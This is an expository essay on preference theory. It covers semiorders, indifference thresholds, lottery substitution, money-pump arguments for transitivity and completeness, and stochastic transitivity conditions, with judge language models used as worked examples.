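Any chooser with a fixed threshold δ satisfies these axioms. For axiom 2, if w scores at least as high as y, then w is more than δ above z, because y is. If y scores higher than w, then y is more than δ above x, because w is. For axiom 3, if z scores at least as high as x, then z beats y, because x does. If z scores lower than x, then z loses to w, because x does.

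Conversely, by the Scott–Suppes theorem, if the preferences on a finite list satisfy the three axioms, they can be represented by scores with a fixed threshold. So a researcher can look for a threshold without knowing any scores, by checking whether the chooser's verdicts satisfy the axioms. Axiom 2 is also the basis of the four-item test that distinguishes a threshold from incomparability.

The axioms involve up to four items at a time, so a test has to examine sets of four. A list of 50 items contains 230,300 such sets, but the researcher can check them all using only the verdicts on the list's 1,225 pairs, as long as the chooser was able to declare ties.

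### Five answers with a threshold of 1

Suppose a judge model compares five answers to the same request. The answers have scores of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the judge prefers one answer to another only if its score is more than 1 higher. The researcher sees the judge's verdicts but not the scores.

| Answer | Score | Beats | Ties with | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | – | A2 | A3, A4, A5 |
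| A2 | 0.6 | – | A1, A3 | A4, A5 |
| A3 | 1.2 | A1 | A2, A4 | A5 |
| A4 | 1.8 | A1, A2 | A3, A5 | – |
| A5 | 2.4 | A1, A2, A3 | A4 | – |

The ten comparisons produce six wins and four ties, and every answer ties with its neighbours. If the researcher put tied answers in the same class, A1 would join A2, A2 would join A3, and so on until all five were together, even though A5 beats A1. Comparing A1 and A2 directly also can't show, on its own, whether A2 is better.

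When the judge is indifferent between two answers, comparisons with other answers can still rank them. A2 ranks above A1 because A3 beats A1 but only ties with A2. A3 ranks above A2 because A3 beats A1 and A2 doesn't. Similarly, A4 ranks above A3 because it beats A2, and A5 ranks above A4 because it beats A3. The researcher must also check that no comparison with another answer implies the opposite order for any of these pairs, and here none does. The order from best to worst is A5, A4, A3, A2, A1, although the judge never preferred an answer to its immediate neighbour.

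Scott and Suppes define this finer order, in which x ranks at least as high as y if everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. Bouyssou and Vincke call it the trace of the preferences and note that, for a semiorder, it can be found by subtracting each item's losses from its wins. The differences for A1 to A5 are −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3.

The finer order makes it possible to construct scores, which is the harder half of the Scott–Suppes theorem. A simplified version of the construction gives the lowest answer, A1, a score of 0 and works upward, keeping the threshold at 1. Each new answer must score higher than all the answers already placed, more than 1 above every answer it beats, and less than 1 above every lower answer it ties with.

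- A2 ties with A1, so it needs a score between 0 and 1, say 0.5.
- A3 beats A1 and ties with A2, so it must lie between 1 and 1.5, say 1.2.
- A4 beats A2 and ties with A3, which leaves the range from 1.5 to 2.2, say 1.7.
- A5 beats A3 and ties with A4, which leaves 2.2 to 2.7, say 2.5.

The next answer can always be given a score that fits its comparisons. Suppose it beats A2 but only ties with A3. Its score must then be more than 1 above A2's and less than 1 above A3's, and this range is never empty because A3 scores higher than A2. An answer placed earlier could rule out the whole range only if it scored 1 or more above A3. But then it would beat A3, and so would the new answer, which ranks above it, contradicting the tie.

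The constructed scores reproduce all ten verdicts but differ from the original scores. The gap between A1 and A2 is 0.5 in the new set and 0.6 in the old one, and a gap of 0.1 would also work with suitable changes elsewhere. The verdicts determine the order of the answers but only put some limits on the gaps between their scores.

How finely the list can be ordered depends on which items are on it. A third answer can separate A1 from A2 by beating A1 but not A2, which requires a score above 1 and no higher than 1.6, or by losing to A2 but not A1, which requires a score of at least −1 and below −0.4. Both ranges are 0.6 wide, the same as the difference between A1 and A2, so the closer two items are, the narrower the ranges become. If the list contained only A1, A2 and A5, then A5 would beat both others, and A1 and A2 would look like perfect substitutes.

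Luce's cups are evenly spaced in sweetness, so there is always a third cup that can reveal the order of two neighbours. Suppose the drinker notices a difference of 51 cups but not of 50. Then cup 51 is worse than cup 0 but ties with cup 1, which shows that cup 1 is sweeter than cup 0. Similar comparisons would put all 401 cups in order, even though the drinker can't distinguish any cup from its neighbour directly. But a real drinker's threshold varies from sip to sip, so the verdicts on pairs near the threshold would vary too.

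Comparisons with third items can also conflict. Suppose a judge model ranks three short answers from best to worst but finds a long essay, with some excellent passages and some poor ones, as good as each of them. The best short answer beats the middle one but not the essay, which suggests that the essay is better than the middle answer. But the middle answer beats the worst one and the essay doesn't, which suggests the opposite. These verdicts violate axiom 3, so no fixed threshold can explain them. They do fit a more general structure that Bouyssou and Vincke describe, the interval order, in which each item occupies a range on the scale and beats another only if its whole range lies higher. The essay would have a wide range. Preferences form a semiorder exactly when third items never conflict in this way, so such conflicts are a useful warning that a semiorder doesn't fit.

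### Replacing a prize in a lottery

Economists also use "substitution" for a principle about lotteries, which are options that yield one of several prizes with known probabilities. Under this principle, replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. For example, if x ∼ y, then a 30% chance of x and a 70% chance of z is as good as a 30% chance of y and a 70% chance of z.

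Under the independence condition of expected utility theory, equally good options can replace each other in a lottery without making it better or worse. As Bouyssou and Vincke state the condition, mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is at least as good. If x and y are equally good, each is at least as good as the other, and this remains true after mixing, so the two mixtures are also equally good.

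Relational substitutability is about comparing x and y with a third item, while lottery substitution is about putting x or y inside a larger option. A chooser can satisfy either principle without satisfying the other.

The first example is a chooser that values a lottery at its expected dollar payoff, plus $10 if the result is certain. It is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $120 or nothing, because it values both at $60. Suppose each option becomes a prize that the chooser wins with probability 1/2, with nothing otherwise. The first is then a 50% chance of $50, worth $25, and the second is a 25% chance of $120, worth $30. The chooser now prefers the second, so lottery substitution fails. Relational substitutability still holds, because the chooser ranks all lotteries by a single number.

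Conversely, a chooser that compares expected utilities but notices only differences greater than 1 violates relational substitutability, as in the case of the five answers, but still treats tied options as interchangeable in lotteries. If x and y tie, their utilities differ by at most 1. Replacing x with y in a lottery changes its expected utility by that difference times the probability of x, which is also at most 1, so the two lotteries tie.

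Deriving utilities from lotteries requires lottery substitution. Suppose a researcher gives $500,000 a utility of 1 and $10 a utility of 0, and the chooser finds a car as good as a 30% chance of $500,000 with $10 otherwise, so the car has a utility of 0.3. Suppose the chooser also finds a horse as good as an even chance of the car or $10. The researcher replaces the car with its equivalent lottery, which turns the even chance of the car into a 15% chance of $500,000 and gives the horse a utility of 0.15. If replacing the car changed the lottery's value, comparing the horse directly with chances of $500,000 could give 0.25 instead, and the horse would have two utilities.

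The calculation also needs relational substitutability, because it treats the horse as interchangeable with a lottery it ties with. With a threshold, even the first step gives the researcher a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the best prize has a utility of 10, the worst 0 and the car 5, with a threshold of 1. The car then ties with every lottery that offers between a 40% and a 60% chance of the best prize. Luce's article examines the case of risk in detail, and the survey *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory* covers expected utility along with consumer choice and social choice. Bouyssou and Vincke point out that the standard methods for building more informative scales rely heavily on transitive indifference, and that extending them to semiorders is not simple.

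A researcher who accepts the stronger conditions gets an interval scale, in which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The researcher can then say that the step from $10 to a horse is as large as the step from a horse to a car. But people's preferences often violate these conditions. Bouyssou and Vincke report that experiments have contradicted the independence condition in predictable and reproducible ways.

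An ordinal ranking doesn't need lottery substitution, because it compares the horse, the car and the money directly, not as prizes in a lottery. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone scores don't need it either, as long as researchers use them only to rank items or to predict choices between them. Researchers do assume lottery substitution if they multiply such a score by a probability and treat the result as an expected utility.

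### A preference or a failure to notice

A violation of substitutability can mean different things, depending on why a tie occurs below the threshold. Either the chooser has no preference between the two items, or it has one and fails to notice that it applies.

The usual motivation for semiorders supports the view that the chooser has failed to notice a difference. Jamison and Lau (1973) write in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that assuming preferences are weak orders implies an almost perfect ability to discriminate, and that semiorders allow for less. On this view, the threshold is a property of the measuring instrument. A pan balance with a stiff pivot may stay level unless the two weights differ by more than a gram. It would not tip for coins of 5.0 and 5.6 grams, but comparisons with other coins would show which is heavier. Likewise, the finer order of the five answers would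 be the judge's real preference, and substitutability would hold for that preference even though it fails for the verdicts.

The analogy is imperfect because a coin has a weight whether or not anyone weighs it, but it is less clear what makes one cup of coffee better for a drinker who can't taste the difference. If the drinker cares only about taste, the tie may leave nothing out. Bouyssou and Vincke also allow for a chooser who sees the difference but doesn't consider it significant. For example, a teacher who treats essays with 71 and 72 marks as equally good hasn't failed to discriminate, because they have read both numbers correctly.

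Suzuki defends thresholds using Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People have limited time and attention, so they look for options that are good enough rather than the best, and this makes it sensible to ignore small differences. Researchers have a similar disagreement about intransitive preferences in general. Some explain them as biases, while others, as Fishburn (1991) notes, think they may reflect truths that emerge from reasoned comparison.

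Someone who thinks that ties reflect a failure to notice can answer that cups 0 and 1 must taste different, since cup 51 is worse than cup 0 but not noticeably worse than cup 1. The other side can reply that this shows how the two cups compare with cup 51, but doesn't show that the drinker has any reason to choose between the two. They disagree about whether a preference between two items depends only on how the chooser compares those two, or on all the comparisons that involve either one.

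A researcher can unknowingly settle whether indifferent options can stand in for each other by choosing a statistical model. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines Luce's two theories of imperfect discrimination, a threshold theory from 1956 and a probabilistic one from 1959, in a single model. For pairs, the 1959 theory has the same form as Bradley–Terry. Items tie only if their scores are exactly equal, and a slight difference in scores moves the choice probabilities slightly away from 1/2. A researcher who fits Bradley–Terry to the verdicts of a chooser with a threshold therefore assumes that every difference in score affects its choices.

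Pointing out the difference to the chooser may show which account is right in a given case. If the drinker wants to eat less sugar and picks the less sweet cup once the labels are visible, the earlier tie was a failure to notice. If the labels make no difference, the drinker doesn't care about a hundredth of a cube. Similarly, when a judge model declares a tie between two long answers, a researcher could tell it that one of them contains a wrong date. The judge may then prefer the other answer, or it may confirm the error and still call the answers equally good. The hint itself could push the judge toward a choice, so the researcher would also need trials in which the hint mentions something irrelevant, such as the number of commas.

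A language model that chooses between short descriptions of outcomes is less likely than a coffee drinker to miss a difference between the options. A model that ties $10,000 with $10,001 has both figures in its prompt. If it can identify the larger sum and still ties them, the finer order would include a preference that the model doesn't act on when it compares the two sums directly.

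## Money-pump arguments and the steps that concern indifference

Many philosophers and economists hold that intransitive preferences are irrational, whether or not a tie hides a difference that the agent failed to notice. Their usual argument is that a trader could exploit an agent with such preferences through a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money.

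The first money-pump example dates from 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells it as a story about a job candidate. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. She starts with the full professorship contract. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes she has her first contract back and has lost $60.

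### A pump for a strict cycle

Suppose an agent owns a horse. It prefers the horse to a kayak, the kayak to a parrot, and the parrot to the horse. A trader makes three offers.

1. The parrot for the horse. The agent prefers the parrot and accepts.
2. The kayak for the parrot. The agent prefers the kayak and accepts.
3. The horse for the kayak and $20. The agent prefers the horse even at that price and accepts.

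The agent now has its horse again and $20 less. To conclude that the cycle is irrational, we need five premises.

- **Stability.** The agent's preferences stay the same during the trades.
- **Price.** If the agent prefers one item to another, there is some sum it would pay to get the better one.
- **Choice.** The agent accepts a trade whenever it prefers what it gets to what it gives up.
- **Exploitation.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
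- **No luck.** If some preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

An agent could escape the money pump by changing its preferences partway through. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't defend cyclic preferences, because the agent escapes only by giving them up.

An online post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, disputes the price premise. The agent might prefer the horse so slightly that it wouldn't pay even the smallest coin to get it. The trader could ask for a small chance of a payment instead, but the post objects that no physical device produces arbitrarily small probabilities. These objections protect very few agents, because the trader only has to charge for one of the three trades. An agent is safe only if it wouldn't pay the smallest coin for any of them.

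### Foresight

The premise about choice is the weakest, because it makes the agent short-sighted. Suppose the agent instead knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. At the third offer, it would pay $20 to get the horse back. Accepting the kayak at the second offer would therefore leave it with the horse minus $20, which is worse for the agent than keeping the parrot. So the agent accepts the first offer, because it prefers the parrot to the horse, then refuses the kayak and pays nothing.

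The trader can respond by repeating any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that an agent with cyclic preferences who reasons backwards then accepts every trade and loses money. But his proof requires the agent to predict that it will choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally, and an agent that has made one or two mistakes may have good reason to expect another.

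In Gustafsson's "upfront" pump, the trader avoids this problem by asking for the money first. The agent again starts with the horse, and the trader leaves as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

1. The agent can pay $20 and keep the horse.
2. If it refuses, it can swap the horse for the kayak.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the horse for the parrot.

The agent would take the parrot at the third offer, so its choice at the second offer is between the kayak and the parrot, and it would take the kayak. Its choice at the first offer is therefore between the horse minus $20 and the kayak. It pays the $20, although it could have kept the horse for free by refusing all three offers.

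The agent doesn't have to trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it could reach the third offer without making a mistake. It would then expect to take the parrot there, so refusing the kayak at the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose it could reach the second offer without making a mistake. It would take the kayak there, so refusing to pay $20 at the first offer would have been a mistake, another contradiction. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational in itself.

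An agent could still decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan, but at the third offer it would have to keep the horse even though it prefers the parrot. Gustafsson rules this out with what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Anyone who thinks a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences will reject the argument at this step.

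The agent could also say that "the horse minus $20" is a different outcome when it could have had the horse for free, and that it prefers the kayak to this outcome. Gustafsson objects that if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, no series of choices could count as irrational. He thinks we should treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference.

*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) avoids backward reasoning. Jones owns one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus a little money, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. She can refuse one trade and still make the others.

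Each trade gives Jones a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two trades. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour and less money than if she had refused them all. Foresight doesn't help her, because if she refuses only the first trade, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry, and she would rather pay the fee and have one of each.

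Dougherty's pump works against fewer agents than Gustafsson's. It doesn't work on alternatives like the three professorships, because the candidate can't hold several of them and trade them separately. Dougherty admits that it also fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but transitive for larger amounts. He also assumes that no choice causes another, because if refusing the first trade would lead Jones to refuse the others, she should refuse it.

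### When the agent may refuse

All of these pumps require a strict preference at every step. The other two ways to violate transitivity involve ties, and an agent that is indifferent between two items has no reason to swap them.

With a threshold, the kayak can tie with both the horse and the parrot while the horse beats the parrot. Following Gustafsson's analysis, suppose the trader tries the upfront pump on an agent with these preferences. The trader asks for $20, then offers the parrot for the horse, then the kayak for the horse. At the last offer, the agent may keep the horse or take the kayak. It finds both at least as good as the parrot, and it prefers the horse to the parrot, so it refuses the parrot. It also refuses to pay the $20, as long as it finds the kayak at least as good as the horse minus $20.

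The trader could instead offer the kayak for the horse, then the parrot for the kayak, and then the horse for the parrot and $20. An agent that looks at each trade separately may accept the first two and will accept the third. It makes all three trades a quarter of the time if it flips a coin whenever it is indifferent, and loses nothing if it keeps what it has in those cases.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if a rational agent must go along with it at every step. If the agent may go along but is free to refuse at some step, the pump is non-forcing. A non-forcing pump can't be relied on to exploit the agent, who might trade a horse for a kayak and then refuse to trade the kayak for a parrot.

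A non-forcing pump still raises a puzzle, because the agent can end up paying for a horse it already owned even though no single choice looks irrational. But to show that the preferences themselves are at fault, a defender of transitivity needs a forcing pump, which requires replacing the ties with strict preferences.

### Adding a small bonus

The trader can break a tie by adding money to one side. The trader offers the kayak and $1 for the horse, then the parrot and $1 for the kayak. If the extra $1 makes the agent prefer each offer, it accepts both. It then pays $20 to exchange the parrot for the horse, and has lost $18 overall.

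This works only if the agent prefers the kayak and $1 to the horse. The agent prefers the kayak and $1 to the kayak alone, and it finds the kayak as good as the horse. The preference the trader needs follows only if we assume that an agent who strictly prefers A to B, and finds B as good as C, also strictly prefers A to C. That is a special case of transitivity, so the argument relies on part of what it is meant to prove. Gustafsson made this criticism in 2010, using the example of a traveller who prefers a free trip to Boston over one that costs $1, but finds a free trip to Austin as good as either.

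With a fixed threshold, the trader would lose money. Suppose the horse is worth $120 to the agent, the kayak $60 and the parrot nothing, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it is worth over $100 more. To make the agent prefer the kayak to the horse, the trader has to offer more than $160 along with the kayak. Getting it to prefer the parrot to the kayak takes more than $160 again. The agent will then pay less than $20 to get the horse back, so the trader loses over $300. If an agent like this accepts only trades that it prefers, each trade makes it more than $100 better off by its own scores, so it can't end up with the option it started with and less money.

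Gustafsson needs only a weaker assumption to money-pump an agent that prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the parrot but finds the horse and the parrot equally good. The assumption is that adding a dollar to one of two equally good items doesn't make it worse than the other. The trader makes four offers, again leaving as soon as the agent accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the horse.
2. Swap the horse for the kayak.
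3. Swap the horse for the parrot and $1.
4. Swap the horse for the parrot.

At the fourth offer, the agent may end up with either the horse or the parrot. At the third, it should take the parrot and $1. That is better than the parrot alone and, if the agent can compare all the options, at least as good as the horse. If the $1 bonus is small enough, the agent prefers the kayak to the parrot and $1, so it would take the kayak at the second offer. At the first offer, it therefore pays $1 to keep its horse.

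This pump doesn't work on the pattern with two ties. Adding a dollar to the kayak may make it better than both the parrot and the horse, and the agent then has no reason to take the parrot along the way. The pump therefore supports the transitivity of strict preference, which both Mazeika and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues use, but not the transitivity of indifference.

Gustafsson has another reply for agents like the traveller, who care about a dollar but can still find two options equally good when one of them comes with the loss of a dollar. Suppose the agent finds the horse and the kayak equally good, even if either comes with a loss of $1 or $2. The trader offers, in order, to leave for $1, to leave for $2, to swap the horse for the kayak, and to swap the horse and $1 for the kayak. Gustafsson's agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids any option that could turn out worse than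 the alternative but could not turn out better.

If the agent refused the third offer, it could end up with the kayak and a dollar less, and could not end up with anything better than the kayak, so it would take the kayak. At the second offer, it is indifferent between the horse minus $2 and the kayak, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2 instead of $1 and could not lead to anything better, so it pays the $1.

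An agent that knows it always keeps what it has when indifferent can avoid the payment, because it can predict that it will refuse all four offers. Gustafsson discusses a similar objection and replies that such a habit doesn't make the other choice irrational, so the agent still has to guard against it. This reply again relies on decision-tree separability.

### Schumm's bundles

In 1987 Schumm tried to turn ties into a strict cycle by combining items into bundles, without using money. In the example, a diner has coffee, tea and porridge for breakfast. Each comes in three degrees of sweetness: best, middle and worst. For each item, the diner can't tell best from middle or middle from worst, but prefers best to worst.

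| Breakfast | Coffee | Tea | Porridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| 2 | Middle | Worst | Best |
| 3 | Worst | Best | Middle |

Breakfast 2 ties with breakfast 1 on coffee and tea but has better porridge. Breakfast 3 ties with breakfast 2 on coffee and porridge but has better tea. Breakfast 1 ties with breakfast 3 on tea and porridge but has better coffee. If the diner strictly prefers any breakfast that is better on one item and tied on the others, these preferences form a cycle, and the trader can use the upfront pump.

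The construction needs nine objects and three separate sets of intransitive preferences, so it does not work against a diner whose indifference is intransitive only for coffee. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) agrees with Gustafsson and Hansson that this limits the argument's scope.

### Three lotteries

Gustafsson's own repair, first published in 2010, needs only one set of three items. It replaces the three parts of the breakfast with three events, such as the results of a die roll.

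| Lottery | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Horse | Kayak | Parrot |
| L2 | Kayak | Parrot | Horse |
| L3 | Parrot | Horse | Kayak |

The argument can be applied to the agent that prefers the horse to the parrot but finds the kayak as good as either. It uses a dominance principle, under which one lottery is better than another if its prize is at least as good in every event and better in at least one event with positive probability.

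- L2 beats L1. They tie on 1 to 4, and on 5 or 6 L2 gives the horse and L1 the parrot.
- L3 beats L2. They tie on 1, 2, 5 and 6, and on 3 or 4 L3 gives the horse and L2 the parrot.
- L1 beats L3. They tie on 3 to 6, and on 1 or 2 L1 gives the horse and L3 the parrot.

This is a strict cycle. If the agent holds L1, the trader first offers to go away in exchange for a small payment, then offers L3, then L2. The agent would accept L2 at the last offer and L3 at the second, so it pays at the first. The same table works for the pattern with two strict preferences and a tie, except that the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

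Gustafsson points out that the standard counterexamples to transitivity, such as the traveller's, don't violate dominance. Someone can therefore accept dominance without already accepting transitivity, whereas accepting the small bonus requires having already accepted transitivity.

### Whether unnoticed losses add up

Dominance treats a tie as no loss, which is the step that a chooser with a threshold has most reason to question. Mongin distinguishes Gustafsson's principle from a weaker one, which applies only if one lottery gives a better prize than the other in every event. He notes that only the weaker principle has universal support. The weaker principle does not apply to the three lotteries, because every comparison between them includes two ties.

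With a fair die, the horse, the kayak and the parrot each have a probability of one third under L1, L2 and L3. L2 is L1 with the prizes assigned to different numbers. Yet dominance implies that the agent prefers L2 to L1, and should therefore pay something to have the prizes reassigned.

The scores of $120, $60 and $0 with a threshold of $100 illustrate the problem from the chooser's point of view. If it exchanges L1 for L2, it loses $60 if the die shows 1 or 2, loses $60 if it shows 3 or 4, and gains $120 otherwise. Each loss is below the threshold, so the chooser wouldn't notice it in a direct comparison, but together the two losses cancel the gain. A chooser that goes by expected scores therefore finds the two lotteries equally good, and there is no cycle.

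A loaded die doesn't restore the cycle. If the die shows 5 or 6 with probability p, exchanging L1 for L2 changes the expected score by 120p − 60(1 − p), or 180p − 60. This is positive only if p is above one third. Likewise, exchanging L2 for L3 raises the expected score only if the probability of a 3 or 4 is above one third, and exchanging L3 for L1 does so only if the probability of a 1 or 2 is above one third. These three probabilities sum to 1, so they can't all be above one third.

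The reply is less convincing if a tie leaves nothing out, as with a drinker who cares only about taste. Such a drinker has no hidden losses to add up, so dominance is harder to reject. Most people would also say that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. With a fair die, this principle makes L1 and L2 equally good, while dominance makes L2 better. Anyone who accepts both principles has to give up the pattern with two ties, even if there is no trader. The argument therefore depends more on the principles about lotteries than on the lost money.

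Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives an example in which small losses count for almost nothing. Fred is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. He prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti because each tastes better, but he prefers pizza to saltimbocca because it is $4 cheaper. Baumann considers this cycle rational and stresses that it doesn't come from a threshold of perception, since Fred sees all the prices.

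In Baumann's illustrative numbers, each step up in taste is worth 0.3 to Fred, and spending an extra $2 subtracts 0.001. When he goes back to pizza, he loses 0.6 from the worse taste and gains 0.799 from the money saved. His net gain over the full cycle is 0.797, although he is eating the same pizza as before. The gains and losses in taste cancel, so the whole surplus comes from counting $4 saved at once as far more than $2 spent twice.

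The chooser with a threshold doesn't have to count this way, because it can add up its small losses across the events of a lottery. Gustafsson's dominance principle requires it to ignore those losses, as Fred nearly does, and it has a cycle that a trader can exploit only if it ignores them.

Nobody in the literature quite makes this reply against Gustafsson, though Mongin and Fishburn come close. Mongin mentions that psychologists often attribute the pattern with two ties to perceptual thresholds, and that an assessment of its rationality might have to take this into account. But he doesn't pursue the point, and he accepts dominance for the sake of argument. More than thirty years before Gustafsson's article, Fishburn (1978) proposed a dominance relation for choosers with intransitive preferences in *Stochastic Dominance Without Transitive Preferences*. It compares lotteries by the probabilities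 of their prizes, so it can't rank L2 above L1 when the die is fair.

A follow-up paper, *Comparing Probability Measures on a Set with an Intransitive Preference Relation*, points out that Fishburn's relation is intransitive when the chooser's preferences over prizes are intransitive. The paper proposes alternatives that rank lotteries transitively even in that case.

### Preferences that depend on the event

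Mongin's own objections concern the events in the table. One is that the agent may believe that some event has no chance of happening, whatever the trader says about the die. If the agent is certain that the die won't show 1 or 2, L1 loses its only advantage over L3 and the cycle breaks. This is a minor problem for Gustafsson's 2022 version, because the no-luck premise means that he needs only one possible situation in which an agent with these preferences trusts the die.

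Mongin's more serious objection is that the agent's preferences between the prizes may change with the event. His example is a climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). The event is her physical condition a year from now, which she can't predict. She will find all three climbs equally dull if she is in excellent shape and equally horrible if she is in poor shape. She cares about height only if she is in fair shape, and even then she can tell two climbs apart only if their heights differ enough. In that case she prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but is indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others.

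If we make three lotteries from these climbs and events, preferences between them depend only on the prizes they give in the event of fair shape. The lottery that gives Mont Blanc in that event is preferred to the one that gives Gran Paradiso, and both tie with the one that gives Monte Rosa. The lotteries repeat the original pattern instead of forming a cycle. Mongin shows that the construction needs at least three strict preferences between prizes across the events, and here there is only one.

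Mongin argues that using a die instead doesn't solve the problem, because the climber still doesn't know what shape she will be in. A roll of 1 or 2 could coincide with any of the three conditions, so she has no single set of preferences for that roll. He concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but doesn't apply to every agent.

The trader could wait until the climber knows she is in fair shape, and roll the die then. Gustafsson's 2022 definitions support a similar reply, because he describes an outcome by everything the agent cares about. "Mont Blanc in fair shape" and "Mont Blanc in excellent shape" are therefore different prizes, and the agent's preferences between fully described prizes no longer depend on the event. But the trader must be able to offer these prizes in every event and in the right order. Gustafsson admits that this is a substantial assumption, since some outcomes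 may not be able to occur in the order a pump requires.

### Completeness

The agents described so far could compare all the items. Transitivity can also fail because two items are incomparable, and then neither the bonus nor the lotteries produce a cycle. Gustafsson therefore first argues that rational preferences are complete, then uses this result in his argument for transitivity.

His argument for completeness uses the same four offers as the case of the cautious agent. He originally designed these offers for incomparable items. If the horse and the kayak are incomparable, they usually remain incomparable after a loss of $1 or $2 on either side. The agent again pays $1 for its own horse. The argument relies on the cautious rule and decision-tree separability, so it is more open to dispute than the pump for a strict cycle.

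In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also defends a weaker condition, strong acyclicity, that doesn't need completeness. Under this condition, if x₁ is at least as good as x₂, x₂ is at least as good as x₃, and so on down to xₙ, then xₙ is not better than x₁. A violation is a closed chain in which every link is a strict preference or a tie and at least one is strict, so the agent has made every comparison that the argument uses. With n items and n events, the table of lotteries turns the chain into a strict cycle, which a longer version of the upfront pump can then exploit.

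Strong acyclicity excludes all three patterns that violate transitivity when preferences are complete. For example, if the parrot is as good as the kayak and the kayak is as good as the horse, then the horse can't be better than the parrot. Strong acyclicity and completeness together imply transitivity. If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then z is not better than x, by strong acyclicity. Since completeness makes x and z comparable, x must be at least as good as z.

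Without completeness, equally good items may not be interchangeable. An agent can find the horse and the kayak equally good and prefer the horse to the parrot, but be unable to compare the kayak with the parrot. This doesn't violate strong acyclicity, because no chain leads from the parrot back to the horse. A researcher therefore can't rely on Gustafsson's argument for strong acyclicity to exchange equally good items unless the agent can compare all the items.

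### A requirement on rational agents

Even a sound money-pump argument shows only what a rational agent's preferences must be like. Gustafsson writes that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a trader who would exploit them. He also doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects.

Someone could take money from a language model whose replies contain a cycle only if the model had something to trade and kept the same preferences from one offer to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 might not meet the second condition, because its choices shifted with the framing of the question. The irrationality of cycles is also no reason to assume that a particular model has none. On Gustafsson's account, a job candidate who pays the dean $60 is irrational, but she still has the preferences that led her to pay.

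## Transitivity when choices are probabilities

The agents in money-pump arguments either prefer the horse to the kayak or they don't, but a respondent who answers the same question 20 times may pick the horse 14 times and the kayak 6 times. Before testing whether such a respondent has transitive preferences, a researcher has to decide what transitivity requires of choice probabilities. There are several proposals, and the same choices can satisfy one and violate another.

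### Four conditions on choice probabilities

Three of the conditions apply when x wins at least half of its comparisons with y and y wins at least half of its comparisons with z. They differ in how often x must then win against z.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x,z) to be at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(x,z) to be at least the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x,z) to be at least the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

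The triangle inequality applies to any three items, whichever of them wins more often:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For example, if x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, then x must beat z at least 80% of the time.

The table applies these conditions to seven imaginary choosers. A chooser passes only if the condition holds for every order of the three items.

| Chooser | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
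|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| F | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

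Strong stochastic transitivity implies the moderate version, which implies the weak one. Choosers D and E show that the weak condition and the triangle inequality are independent, since each chooser passes one and fails the other.

The moderate condition implies the triangle inequality. We can label any three items so that x wins at least half the time against y, and y at least half the time against z. The moderate condition then says that P(x,z) is at least the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z), so P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) is at most the larger of them, which can't exceed 1. The six orders of the three items produce only one other inequality, P(x,z) ≤ P(x,y) + P(y,z), which holds because the right-hand side is at least 1.

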